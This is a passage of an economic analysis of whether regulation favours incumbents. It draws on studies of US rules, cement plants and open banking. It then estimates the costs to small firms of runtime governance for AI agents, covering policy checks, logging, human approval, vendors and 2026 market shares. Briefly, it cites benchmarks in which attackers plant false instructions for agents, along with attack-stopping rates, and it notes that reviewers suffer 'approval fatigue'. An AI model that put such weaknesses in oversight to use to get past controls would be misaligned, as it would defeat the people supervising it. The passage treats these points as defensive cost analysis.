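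Gutiérrez and Philippon's *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from data on new firms. It uses Tobin's Q, the market value of an industry's firms divided by the cost of replacing their assets. A high Q means that investors value the industry at more than it would cost to build, which should attract entrants. High-Q industries did attract more entrants until the late 1990s, but entry then largely stopped responding to Q. Gutiérrez and Philippon attribute the change to regulation and lobbying rather than technology, and find that regulation held back small firms most in industries that lobbied heavily. That pattern suggests political influence, but causation could also run the other way, since leaders that are already pulling ahead have more money to lobby with.

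Singla finds that after the late 1990s, entry responded less to Tobin's Q where small firms bore relatively more of the regulatory cost. Before then, when small firms on average bore less cost per employee than large ones, the relationship was slightly positive. If that is right, the amount of regulation matters less than how its cost is divided between small and large firms.

### A study that found no effect

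*Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) came to the opposite conclusion. It tested the idea that rules do harm as they pile up, even if each is worthwhile. Marginal Revolution's *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018) quotes the economist Michael Mandel, who compared such rules to pebbles in a stream, where one changes nothing but a hundred can dam it.

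Goldschlag and Tabarrok used RegData, a database that estimates how much federal regulation applies to each industry from the text of the Code of Federal Regulations. They compared these estimates with the rates at which workplaces opened and jobs appeared and disappeared between 1999 and 2011. They found no significant relationship in several models, so the growth of federal rules could not explain why the United States was producing fewer new businesses.

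Singla offers two reasons for the disagreement. The length of a rule is a poor guide to its cost in dollars, which makes a real effect harder to detect. An industry average can also hide opposite effects on small and large firms. In Singla's estimates, the 1.5% fall in employment at small workplaces and the 1.4% rise at large ones would nearly cancel if the two groups were the same size. This second reason is a good explanation for finding no effect on jobs, but it is less convincing for openings, because most new workplaces are small, although a new branch of a large chain also counts as one.

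Reverse causation could also work in the other direction. If agencies write most of their rules for fast-growing industries, that growth could hide the damage the rules do.

The choice of method matters. A 2017 study by Bailey and Thomas also used RegData and found that employment fell in industries where regulation was rising. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, one of the study's two authors calls Singla's paper a much better version of what they had tried to do. Even so, Goldschlag and Tabarrok's result is a useful check on sweeping claims. A rule can shut small firms out of one market without explaining an economy-wide decline. Anyone who blames regulation for the national fall in start-ups has to explain why their test did not detect it.

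### The heaviest share at 500 employees

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimate compliance spending from the staff firms employ, since agencies' forecasts of a rule's cost may be too high or too low. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation and combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. They then applied the scores to payroll data from about 1.2 million US workplaces for 2002 to 2014. Their measure, RegIndex, is the share of a firm's wage bill that goes to compliance. It averages between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly they define compliance.

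Firms with about 500 employees spend the largest share, 47% higher than the smallest firms and 18% higher than the largest. Trebbi and Zhang give the same figures in the published version. These figures imply that the largest firms spend a share about 25% higher than the smallest do. The pattern holds within industries and states, and even when the researchers follow the same firm as its size changes.

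Part of the conflict with Singla's figures comes from differing definitions. For listed companies, Singla counts every firm with fewer than 500 employees as small, so the small group includes some of the firms near Trebbi and colleagues' peak. Singla also includes machinery and materials and divides costs equally among workplaces, while RegIndex counts only wages. When Trebbi and colleagues added equipment, measured costs rose by about 20%, but mid-sized firms still paid the highest share.

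Trebbi and colleagues find evidence for two reasons why the compliance burden rises as firms grow, then falls beyond about 500 employees. It rises because many rules exempt small firms or apply in full only above a certain size. It falls because large firms can hand compliance over to specialists. The researchers also tested whether stricter enforcement at some firm sizes contributes to the pattern, and found no evidence that it does.

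If regulation burdens mid-sized firms most, it may do little to prevent start-ups from opening but make it harder for them to grow into serious rivals. A firm with 500 employees has outgrown the small-firm exemptions but does not yet have a large firm's compliance department. Counts of new firms would not show this form of entrenchment, because they could stay high even if hardly any start-ups grew large enough to challenge the leaders.

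The sums seem too small to have that effect by themselves. If the smallest firms spend 1% of their payroll on compliance, a firm with 500 employees and a payroll of €30 million would spend 1.47%, or about €441,000 a year. At the largest firms' rate it would spend about €374,000, so its disadvantage is €67,000 a year, roughly the cost of one employee.

However, RegIndex leaves out much of what could stop a start-up. It covers only existing firms and does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up compliance systems. It also omits owners' unpaid paperwork and the fees of outside lawyers and consultants. Industry surveys put those fees at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but the share could be much higher at a firm too small to employ a compliance officer. The study is therefore better evidence about the burden of running a regulated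 business than about the cost of entering one.

### Fewer new cement plants

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied a rule that raised the cost of entering the market for Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete. Cement is heavy and cheap, so most firms sell it close to the plant, and a typical regional market in the United States has about four firms.

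The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required cement plants to obtain operating permits and report their emissions, which industry sources expected to cost $5–10 million per plant. New plants also had to pass an environmental certification, which cost another $5–10 million. The government did not issue the final emission limits for 12 years, so for the rest of the 1990s the law made it more expensive to build a plant but hardly changed the cost of producing cement.

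Ryan's data, which cover 1980 to 1999, include 15 entries before 1990 and four afterwards. Exits fell from 51 to six, so anyone looking only at closures would have concluded that the law helped small producers. Ryan then built a model in which firms decide whether to enter, expand or leave, and estimated the entry costs that would explain their behaviour. The average entry cost rose by 22%, from $183 million to $223 million.

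That increase of about $40 million is at least four times the industry's estimate of the certification cost. Delays and legal risk may account for the difference, or something else may have discouraged entry after 1990, since Ryan compares the industry before and after the law without using an unaffected industry as a control. Reverse causation is less of a concern, because Congress wrote the law for major polluters in general, not in response to concentration in the cement industry. Weak demand is also an unlikely explanation, because US cement consumption rose by 28% between 1990 and 1998, though imports supplied about 40% of the increase.

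Ryan used the model to simulate a market with two established producers and two potential entrants. With the higher entry costs, all four firms are active 40% less often, and cement costs about 2% more. Buyers lose $63 million over the life of the market, while the largest producer gains $33 million, well above the cost of its permit. In a market that starts with no producers, total profits fall by $11 million because every firm has to pay the higher entry cost, so such a rule benefits only firms that are already producing when it takes effect.

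These estimates are uncertain. The largest producer's gain has a standard error of $19 million, so the true gain could be close to zero. Extrapolating to the whole country gives a combined loss to buyers and producers of at least $810 million, with a standard error of $486 million. This figure excludes the benefits of cleaner air, which might exceed the loss.

The cement case is also a reason to expect less from specialist compliance suppliers. Firms planning a new plant could hire environmental engineers to write the required reports, but each report covered the air and water around one site, so the next client could not reuse it.

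### A rule that gives entrants what they lack

Open banking rules show that regulation can also help new firms enter. A bank's rivals usually cannot see its customers' income, spending and repayments. Open banking lets customers have their bank share these records with other banks or with fintechs, technology companies that offer financial services. Columbia Business School reports that researchers found such policies in 49 of the 168 countries they studied.

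In an early draft of *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Buchak and Gornall (2022) estimated that venture capital investment in fintechs rose by 50% after a country adopted open banking, and that broader policies had larger effects. In a later version, Babina and colleagues add detailed data from the United Kingdom and find that open banking there gave consumers access to financial advice and credit, and that small and medium-sized businesses formed new lending relationships with fintechs.

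An example shows why the data matter so much to a lender. A hundred businesses each want to borrow €10,000 for a year, and ten of them will repay nothing. If a fintech lends to all of them, it has to charge the 90 good borrowers about 11% to cover its losses. But the bank can recognise 80 of the good borrowers from their account records and offers them loans at 5%. The fintech is left with ten good borrowers and ten bad ones, so it would have to charge 100% to break even, however efficient it is. If the 80 share their records with the fintech, it can recognise them too and offer them 4%.

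Fintechs' record before open banking fits this explanation. According to Babina and colleagues, fintechs did well in lending where customer data mattered little, such as US mortgages with government-sponsored backing and pandemic relief loans. They did less well with "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for that backing and require the lender to judge the borrower.

The 50% figure probably overstates the policy's effect, because reverse causation is a problem here too. Countries where consumers trust fintechs are more likely to adopt open banking, and investors may favour fintechs in those countries anyway. Investment also measures attempts to compete, which may not win customers from the banks. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* presents a model in which open banking makes some customers pay more for credit, including those who are costly to serve and those who value their privacy.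 Once most good borrowers share their records, a lender may suspect that anyone who refuses has something to hide.

A duty to give access mainly burdens the incumbent, and it gives the entrant something it could not have bought or built. Documentation requirements burden both, and they help the entrant only if unreliable firms cannot produce the same proof, as with certificates. Most runtime rules for AI agents are duties to document and control. A rule that obliged vendors to let outside suppliers' controls intercept an agent's actions would also be a duty to give access.

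### Features that separate the cases

The cases differ in several ways, so the table below cannot isolate the effect of any single feature. It suggests that regulation is most likely to entrench incumbents when a rule adds a large fixed cost to entry, specialists cannot spread that cost over many clients, and the entrant gets nothing in return. Exemptions for small firms can change the outcome even when the costs are fixed, as they may have done in US retail.

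| Rule | Fixed or variable cost | Entry or operating burden | Can specialists supply compliance? | Does it open access? | Effect on small or new firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act amendments, cement | Fixed | Mainly entry | Yes, but separately for each site | No | Fewer entrants; established producers probably gained |
| US environmental, safety and similar rules | Singla treats all of it as fixed | Mainly operating | Varies by rule | Rarely | Small workplaces shrank and large ones grew; retail was an exception |
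| GDPR | Both | Both | Partly, for example with consent tools | Mostly not | Websites dropped small vendors, at least for a time |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404 | Mostly fixed | Operating, and only for listed companies | Yes, but separately for each company | No | Higher costs relative to revenue; effect on market shares unknown |
| Open banking | Falls mainly on banks | Lowers a barrier to entry | Yes, through firms that connect fintechs to many banks | Yes | More investment in fintechs and new lending relationships |

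## What runtime governance of agents costs, and who pays

How much agent rules will burden small firms depends largely on how much of the cost is fixed. Engineers have measured how runtime controls affect an agent's speed and success rate, and cloud companies publish prices for these controls, so it is already possible to estimate which costs fall more heavily on small firms and which grow with use.

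| Requirement | Type of cost | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and instructions for use | Fixed for each agent, with updates when it changes | Agent provider |
| Quality management | Fixed for each firm | Agent provider |
| Policy engine, agent identities, stop mechanism | Mostly fixed | Agent provider or deployer, depending on who controls the agent's access to tools |
| Writing and tuning the rulebook | Mostly fixed for each use | Deployer, often with the agent provider's help |
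| Policy checks | Per action | Whoever runs the policy engine |
| Logging | Per action, plus storage | Agent provider and deployer |
| Human approval | Per escalated action, with a minimum number of staff | Deployer |
| Legitimate work that the controls block | Per action | Deployer |

### Official estimates of the fixed costs

The EU's cost estimates for the AI Act date from 2021, before today's agents existed. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus proposal, still relies on them. By these estimates, a provider's documentation and information duties cost about €8,000 per high-risk system. The Commission expected compliance to cost all providers together at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

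These totals assume that technical standards are available. The Commission asked companies that had signed its voluntary AI Pact how much more they would pay without standards, and arrived at an average of 34%. But the average is 34% only if one counts the 40% of companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Among the companies that answered, the average is about 57%.

A bigger problem is the cost of quality management, meaning the written procedures a firm follows to design, test and correct its product. In 2021 Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published an estimate that included hundreds of thousands of euros for a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already had a quality management system.

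Both sides may be right about different firms. A maker of medical devices already has a quality system and an outside body that inspects it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the same body may also carry out the AI Act's assessment if it is accredited for both. A two-year-old start-up with a recruitment agent probably has neither. The official estimate thus leaves out a cost that established firms have already paid and new ones have not, and this kind of cost deters entry.

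The Commission proposed letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality system, and expected about 7,000 more companies to benefit. It did not estimate how much each would save, because it had no reliable cost data. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two higher estimates of the total burden, one from 2021 of up to 17% of an AI system's total cost and one from 2024 of up to €400,000 for some types of system. A firm with €1 million in revenue could absorb a cost of €8,000 but probably would not survive one of €400,000, so the official and academic figures are too far apart to show how serious the burden is for small firms. None of them measures the cost of checking an agent's actions.

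### Delay and computing power

A rule check compares a proposed action with written conditions and needs no AI model, so it is fast. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) timed one at less than 0.001 milliseconds, and at about 0.1 milliseconds when the system also signed a record of every decision. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reports under 10 milliseconds for a prototype that sends each request to a separate policy engine. Microsoft reports under 0.1 milliseconds for its own free tool in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026).

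*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that access checks, data checks and logging together took about 0.2 milliseconds per round in a test set-up, but 41 to 69 milliseconds in a working product that wrote its log to a database. That was still under 0.2% of the total time, because the language model took much longer to respond.

Some rules are too vague to write as conditions. A shop that forbids its agent to promise anything that contradicts the returns policy, for example, needs a second AI model to read the conversation and enforce the rule. In *Safety Sentry* (2026), such a model took 1.57 seconds to review each step, while the agent itself needed 3.75 seconds. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model-based checker added 13 to 45 seconds to each airline customer-service task, depending on the model, and raised the cost of running the tests by 7% to 21%, or about 0.7 to 1.6 cents per task.

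Firms can avoid much of this by using the second model sparingly. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) settles most cases with quick checks and calls its AI judge on only 3.1% of actions, which cuts the average delay from 2.4 seconds per run to 0.07. In *VIGIL* (2026), enforcement took 4.38 seconds per run, but 92.5% of that time was spent on a single model call that turns written instructions into checkable rules. A firm can store and reuse those rules, which turns a recurring cost into a fixed one.

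Nearly all of these measurements come from researchers testing their own systems, usually without heavy traffic. But computing costs rise roughly in proportion to use, so they would do little to favour large firms even if the true figures were several times higher. A large firm may negotiate cheaper access to models, but that advantage exists without regulation.

The cost of logging is harder to predict, because nobody has settled how detailed the evidence must be. According to the opening post of *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, the largest uncertainty that deployers report is whether the bodies that assess high-risk systems want records for each action, session or day.

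### Legitimate work that the controls block

Runtime controls also stop agents from doing things they should do. Several teams have measured this on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant false instructions.

Ali and colleagues ran the benchmark's correct actions through a simple rule-based gateway, which left 91 of 97 tasks unaffected. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), strict rules lowered a live agent's task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the researchers simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the largest losses. An agent with only the benchmark's built-in defence completed 83.7% of its tasks. That fell to 62.5% when the researchers added rules about where the data in each action had come from,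 and to 33.2% with a different set of rules that restricted how information could flow.

The last two results come from the same policy engine, so the rules account for the 29-point difference. Well-chosen rules may not reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents on three benchmarks completed at least as many tasks with rule-based guardrails as without them. Without guardrails, 20% to 78% of their runs broke a rule that the guardrails could have enforced.

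Tightening the controls also blocks more legitimate requests. In tests on synthetic requests, Ali and colleagues stopped 75% of attacks while wrongly denying just under 5% of legitimate requests. A stricter risk threshold stopped 83% of attacks but wrongly denied 19% of legitimate ones.

Tickets that the agent fails to finish can easily cost more than the computing. If each one takes $5 worth of a person's time, a drop of 13.9 percentage points in completed tickets adds about 70 cents to the average ticket, compared with about a cent for a model-based check. A firm can reduce this loss by tuning its rulebook. Tuning is a fixed investment that is easier to afford at scale, so a firm's cost per ticket depends partly on whether it has made that investment.

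### The cost of human attention

Human approval is usually the most expensive control per action. At €40 an hour, the rate the European Commission assumes for staff in information services, a one-minute review costs about €0.67.

The better a firm can tell which results are doubtful, the fewer it has to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. An incumbent with years of logs should find it easier to identify doubtful results, so its review cost per action may be lower even under the same rule.

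Small firms also face a minimum staffing cost. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, even if a request arrives only once an hour. A small shop can instead let refunds wait until morning, but its customers will notice the delay.

Agents already seem to spend some of their time waiting. *TraceLab* (2026) analyses 253,391 tool calls by the coding agent Codex and finds that 18.6% of the time passed outside the tools. The typical gap lasted 0.13 seconds, but the longest 1% lasted ten seconds or more. The researchers suspect approvals cause these long gaps, though their data do not separate approvals from other delays.

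More reviews do not necessarily make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so someone who has approved 300 harmless actions is likely to approve a harmful one. Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. Their agreement on 125 actions was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told US officials that "approval fatigue" is a core weakness, and Microsoft argued for escalating only uncertain or high-impact actions. All three sell agents and would like fewer interruptions, but the independent evidence supports their view. A rule that required approval for every action would therefore be expensive for everyone and might protect people less than a selective one.

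### Build or buy: an illustrative example

Suppose a firm can build its own runtime controls for $600,000 a year, regardless of how many actions its agents take, or rent them for $20,000 a year plus $0.001 per action. The example leaves out running costs that are the same either way, such as the pay of human reviewers.

| | 10 million actions a year | 10 billion actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Build: total | $600,000 | $600,000 |
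| Build: per action | $0.06 | $0.00006 |
| Buy: total | $30,000 | $10.02 million |
| Buy: per action | $0.003 | $0.001 |

If both firms build, the small one pays 1,000 times as much per action as the large one. The small firm pays 50 times as much if it buys while the large one builds. Building becomes cheaper than buying above 580 million actions a year.

How much a 50-fold cost disadvantage hurts a small firm depends on what each action earns. If a resolved ticket takes ten actions and brings in $1, the controls cost the small firm 60 cents per ticket if it builds them and 3 cents if it buys them, compared with 0.06 cents for the large firm. A good product can make up for a 3-cent disadvantage but would struggle to make up for 60 cents. Human review may matter more than whether the firm builds or buys. If the small firm has a person review 1% of its actions for one minute each, at €40 an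 hour, it spends about €67,000 a year, more than twice the price of the bought controls.

Actual prices in 2026 were much lower than the $0.001 in the example. Serverworks' *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する*, a Japanese guide to pricing at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists $0.000025 per policy check and $5 per million tool calls as of 11 March. The two charges add up to $0.00003 per action. AWS requires no minimum fee or upfront commitment, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*.

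At those prices, 10 million checked actions cost $300. If the small firm still spends $20,000 a year setting up and maintaining its rules, that work makes up more than 98% of its bill. The large firm would probably rent too, since 10 billion actions would cost it $300,000, half the price of building. The policy engine is therefore no longer much of a barrier to entry. Deciding what the engine should enforce is still expensive, as are the documentation, reviewers and audits, which the price per action doesn't cover.

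### Who supplies the controls

The cheapest option is free, open-source software such as the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft released in April 2026 under the MIT licence. The licence lets anyone use, change and resell the toolkit, which includes a policy engine, agent identities, an emergency stop, and tools for collecting evidence of compliance. It works with agent frameworks from other companies, including Google and LangChain, so a start-up does not have to rebuild its agent to use it.

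Free software still takes work to install and maintain. *Agent Governance Toolkit Assess*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, advises firms to wait before relying on the toolkit in production because its components are still changing, and to budget for migration even with minor releases. Rubinlake expects the main burden for most teams to be deciding who owns the rules rather than running the engine, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

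Cloud companies sell controls as part of their platforms. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that turns plain-language rules into policy code and checks each of the agent's requests from outside the agent. This lowers a fixed cost, because a shop owner can write "no refunds above €200" without hiring a programmer. AWS has since added rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account, according to a post reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. A small firm can therefore pay AWS for a control that blocks a refund after a change of payout account.

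Microsoft also sells Agent 365, which registers, monitors and restricts a company's agents, at a list price of $15 per user per month (Microsoft, 2026). At that price, a shop with ten users would pay $1,800 a year, and a company with 10,000 would pay $1.8 million. Pricing by user therefore suits small deployers better than a flat fee would.

Specialists such as Kyvvu also exist, but it is hard to tell how many will last. *This Week in Agent Infrastructure* (Hayes, 2026) lists the start-up MintMCP alongside ServiceNow, Citrix and CrowdStrike, which have added agent controls to products that companies already use. The article appears to be machine-written, so it is better treated as a lead than as evidence. But the pattern is plausible, because a buyer who already pays for a security platform has little reason to add another supplier.

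With any of these products, a firm still has to translate its legal duties into rules. Joshi and colleagues point out that standards for agents describe what a firm must control but not how. US bank regulators gave even less direction in April 2026, when they excluded agentic AI from their new guidance on model risk but left each bank responsible for governing it. Common policy languages can allow or forbid an action, but they have no built-in way to express a duty that follows from it, such as telling the head of security after an agent installs software. A firm with many such duties has to program them itself.

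### Does renting create a new dependence?

A start-up that rents its controls from Microsoft or AWS avoids a large fixed cost, but it depends on a company that also sells agents or the tools to build them. In the illustrative example, the supplier could raise its price from $0.001 to almost $0.058 per action before it became cheaper for the small firm to build its own controls. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs describes this opportunity. There is no evidence that suppliers are exploiting it, and current prices suggest that they are competing with each other.

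Open-source software limits how much a supplier could charge. If adapting a free toolkit cost the small firm $100,000 a year, it would switch once the rented service cost more than $0.008 per action. Microsoft cannot withdraw the code it has already released under the MIT licence. Its toolkit also accepts rules written in Cedar, the open-source policy language that AWS uses, so a firm that switches may be able to keep many of its rules. Agent identities, logs and connections to other systems would probably be harder to move.

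Microsoft has said that no single vendor should control agent governance and that it hopes to transfer the toolkit to a foundation. Rubinlake's assessment still lists that transfer as pending. Meanwhile, Microsoft's developer blog presents the toolkit as one half of a complete system, with Microsoft's own framework for building agents as the other half. Its announcement recommends Microsoft's cloud as the fastest way to deploy the toolkit, so the company can give the toolkit away and still earn money from the products and services around it.

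Bundling may be a greater danger to newcomers than price. Microsoft includes Agent 365 in its E7 suite with office software, security tools and its own AI assistant, Copilot. At launch, agents from partners such as Zendesk and Genspark worked with Agent 365 without integration work by the customer. An IT department that has bought the suite will find Copilot easiest to approve, followed by agents from listed partners and then one from an unknown start-up. Even if the start-up's controls are excellent, the customer must do extra work to see them in the same dashboard.

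The bundle also has features that work against lock-in. In May 2026, Microsoft began previewing a connection that lets Agent 365 list agents running on the AWS and Google clouds. A start-up could find it easier to make its agents manageable through a customer's existing system than to persuade the customer to trust a new one. The benefit depends on Microsoft keeping the system open to rivals, which it currently does by choice.

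Deployers face a further problem if they cannot inspect the controls they rent. In the Futurium discussion, Remy Wehrung warned that firms might have to prove compliance through systems they are not allowed to verify. A shop also needs to know why a system blocked a refund, even if the supplier's reputation may reassure a regulator.

### Who can pass the costs on

A firm that has a duty under the AI Act can sometimes pass the cost on to others if it has enough bargaining power. A model provider has duties for its model, but it does not have to run the controls on every agent that other companies build with that model. Some controls increase model providers' sales, because when a second model checks each action, the agent provider or deployer buys more computing from that model's supplier.

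An agent provider can pass on the cost of a rule to its customers only if its rivals, including the larger ones, face a similar cost. A start-up whose controls cost 3 cents per ticket must absorb nearly all of that if the market leader spends only a fraction of a cent.

The provider may be able to shift some of the work to its deployers, however. As *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains, the provider of a high-risk system must write instructions that its deployers have to follow. If the instructions for a recruitment agent call for a person to review every rejection, the employer pays for that person. A market leader can impose such terms on a small employer, but a start-up looking for its first customers is more likely to accept extra duties itself, such as supplying detailed logs or covering losses from the agent's mistakes.

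A bank that builds its own credit-scoring agent has no outside provider to share these duties with. It faces the deployer's obligations and, as a provider, must also monitor the system after release, according to *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the Spanish bank Santander. They expect runtime controls to cause wrongful stops, delays and lost business, but they have tested their proposal only in simulations. A large bank can assign the work to its existing risk and audit departments, while a small lender would more likely buy an agent and accept the vendor's terms.

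### How well the precedents fit

None of the earlier laws resembles runtime governance as a whole, but each resembles part of it.

| Agent requirement | Closest precedent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, quality management and audits | Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404 | Agents change more often than accounting controls, and going private is no escape |
| Policy engine and stop mechanism | Sarbanes-Oxley's internal controls | One supplier can build the software once for thousands of firms |
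| Logging and policy checks | GDPR's recurring data costs | Small firms can rent checks at the same list price as large ones |
| Human approval | Separation of duties under Sarbanes-Oxley | Auditors can test a sample, while approvals grow with the number of escalated actions |
| A deployer's vetting of its agent vendors | GDPR and website vendors | Replacing an agent may disrupt a business far more than removing an advertising vendor |
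| Letting outside tools inspect or stop an agent | Open banking | Vendors mostly do this voluntarily |

The GDPR's effect on vendors could be stronger for agents, because a shop is likely to use fewer agents than a website uses vendors, so a newcomer has fewer chances to get in. It could also be weaker, because a shop that has built its refund process around an agent is less likely to remove it within a week over a new legal risk.

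When companies first complied with Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley in 2004, people had to do almost all the writing and testing. AI can now do part of that work. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that manual methods will be too slow for future AI systems, whatever they cost. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act, including its rules on record-keeping and human oversight. In *Sapien* (2026), software generated the rules for each task. Agents under those rules succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without restrictions. Rules that got in the way often did so because the generator could not see the systems the agent would work in and made wrong assumptions about the data. A small firm may therefore avoid most of the drafting but still need someone who knows the business to correct the rules.

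Cheaper paperwork should help small firms most, because they have the least revenue over which to spread its cost. But it may also be a weaker sign of quality, because unreliable vendors can produce it just as easily. Cautious buyers may then ask for an independent audit that AI has not made cheaper.

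## The agent market in 2026 and what firms say about the rules

By late 2026, a year before the first of the EU's high-risk duties was due to apply, a handful of companies already led most of the agent market. Their lead varied across the models that agents run on, the agents, the phones and office software people use to reach them, and the tools that govern agents.

### Shares at each layer

The most detailed figures on models come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that companies were spending $177 billion a year on using AI. A Chinese newspaper report, 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the breakdown. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 69% of the total, up from 50% a year earlier. In the narrower market for model APIs, which let other companies' software use a model, Anthropic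 had 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%.

These API shares give an HHI of at least 4,067. The previous year's shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which give at least 2,770. Both figures depend on Menlo's estimates, and Menlo profits if Anthropic does well. Its survey covered nearly 400 decision-makers, all in the United States, so the shares are a poor guide to Europe or Asia. API spending also excludes Google's use of its models in its own products.

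Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a larger share of the market by use than by spending. They processed 19% of the text that US companies put through AI models, up from 11% a year earlier. Their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens (small units of text) and closed models cost about $0.70. Chinese developers took 89% of the spending on open-weight models, and one of them, Moonshot, took 61% with its Kimi models. A start-up that needs a model for its agent therefore has more alternatives to the three leaders than one would guess from the leaders' revenue.

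Coding agents are the best-documented category. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies hold about 70% of that spending and that one of them has more than half of the total, so the HHI must be above 2,900. There seem to be no comparable figures for agents that handle refunds or rank job applicants, although the AI Act treats those two kinds very differently.

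*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), a study by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world's AI agent sector. The figure comes from Sensor Tower, a company that measures app use, and covers only AI assistants. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's shares of the AI assistant market at the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and about 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude, which add up to 84.4%. These shares measure audience, including people who only chat with an assistant, rather than what businesses pay for agents.

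Even for assistants, the ranking depends on the measure. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter, so Claude is not in the top three by time spent.

| Layer | What the figure measures | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | US-surveyed companies' API spending, September 2026 (岳) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,070 |
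| Coding agents | Companies' spending, 2026 (Rojas) | Two companies, about 70% | Above 2,900 |
| Consumer assistants | Audience, May 2026 (Nolan) | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | 3,030 to 3,160 |
| Distribution | Agents that people reach through a phone system or office suite | No sound figure | – |
| Governance tools | Sales or use | No sound figure | – |

The available numbers on distribution describe the older products. Android runs on more than seven in ten smartphones in France, and WhatsApp has about three billion users, but neither number measures how many people use an agent because it came with the phone or the app. Sales would be a poor measure of governance tools, because Microsoft gives one toolkit away and sells others in a bundle.

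Concentration has fallen among assistants and risen among model APIs, so evidence about the agent market can support either trend, depending on which is measured. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that relies on press reports of Sensor Tower's data, puts ChatGPT's share of the assistant market at 65.3% in December 2024. That share alone would contribute 4,264 points to the index, so concentration among assistants fell by at least 1,100 points in 17 months. In the model API market, it rose by about as much in one year.

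### What concentrates the market without any agent rule

Training a leading model costs so much that few companies attempt it, but a company can sell an agent without training a model. The Autorité de la concurrence concludes that companies can enter the agent market more easily than the model market, but that growing is harder than entering. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers more than 100 models from several developers, and Google's equivalent offers more than 200. Even Amazon and Apple, which could presumably afford to train whatever models they need, use other companies' models in some of their assistants.

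A company that rents its model depends on the supplier, which sets the price, decides when to update the model, and may forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, as OpenAI's terms do. The supplier may also compete with its customers, as Anthropic does by supplying models to the coding tool Cursor while selling Claude Code. *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes this as an inherent conflict of interest and recommends requiring model providers to treat the companies that build on their models neutrally. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, though the Autorité doubts that they will always be good enough to compete.

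Agents are also expensive to run. The Autorité cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that an AI answer cost about 4 cents in 2023, while an agent handling a complex task costs $1.20 on average in 2026. At the AWS prices given earlier, checking ten actions against a rulebook costs 0.03 cents, or one four-thousandth of the $1.20. Having a person spend a minute reviewing one action in a hundred adds about 7 euro cents per ten-action task. EY's average is rough and a simple refund would cost less, but for agents that do long tasks, computing is likely to cost much more than runtime controls.

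Companies that own data centres have a cost advantage because they pay what computing power costs to produce, while everyone else pays the market price. Specialists often have to buy computing power from competitors. Anthropic gets it from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and since May 2026 from SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, the maker of the Grok assistant.

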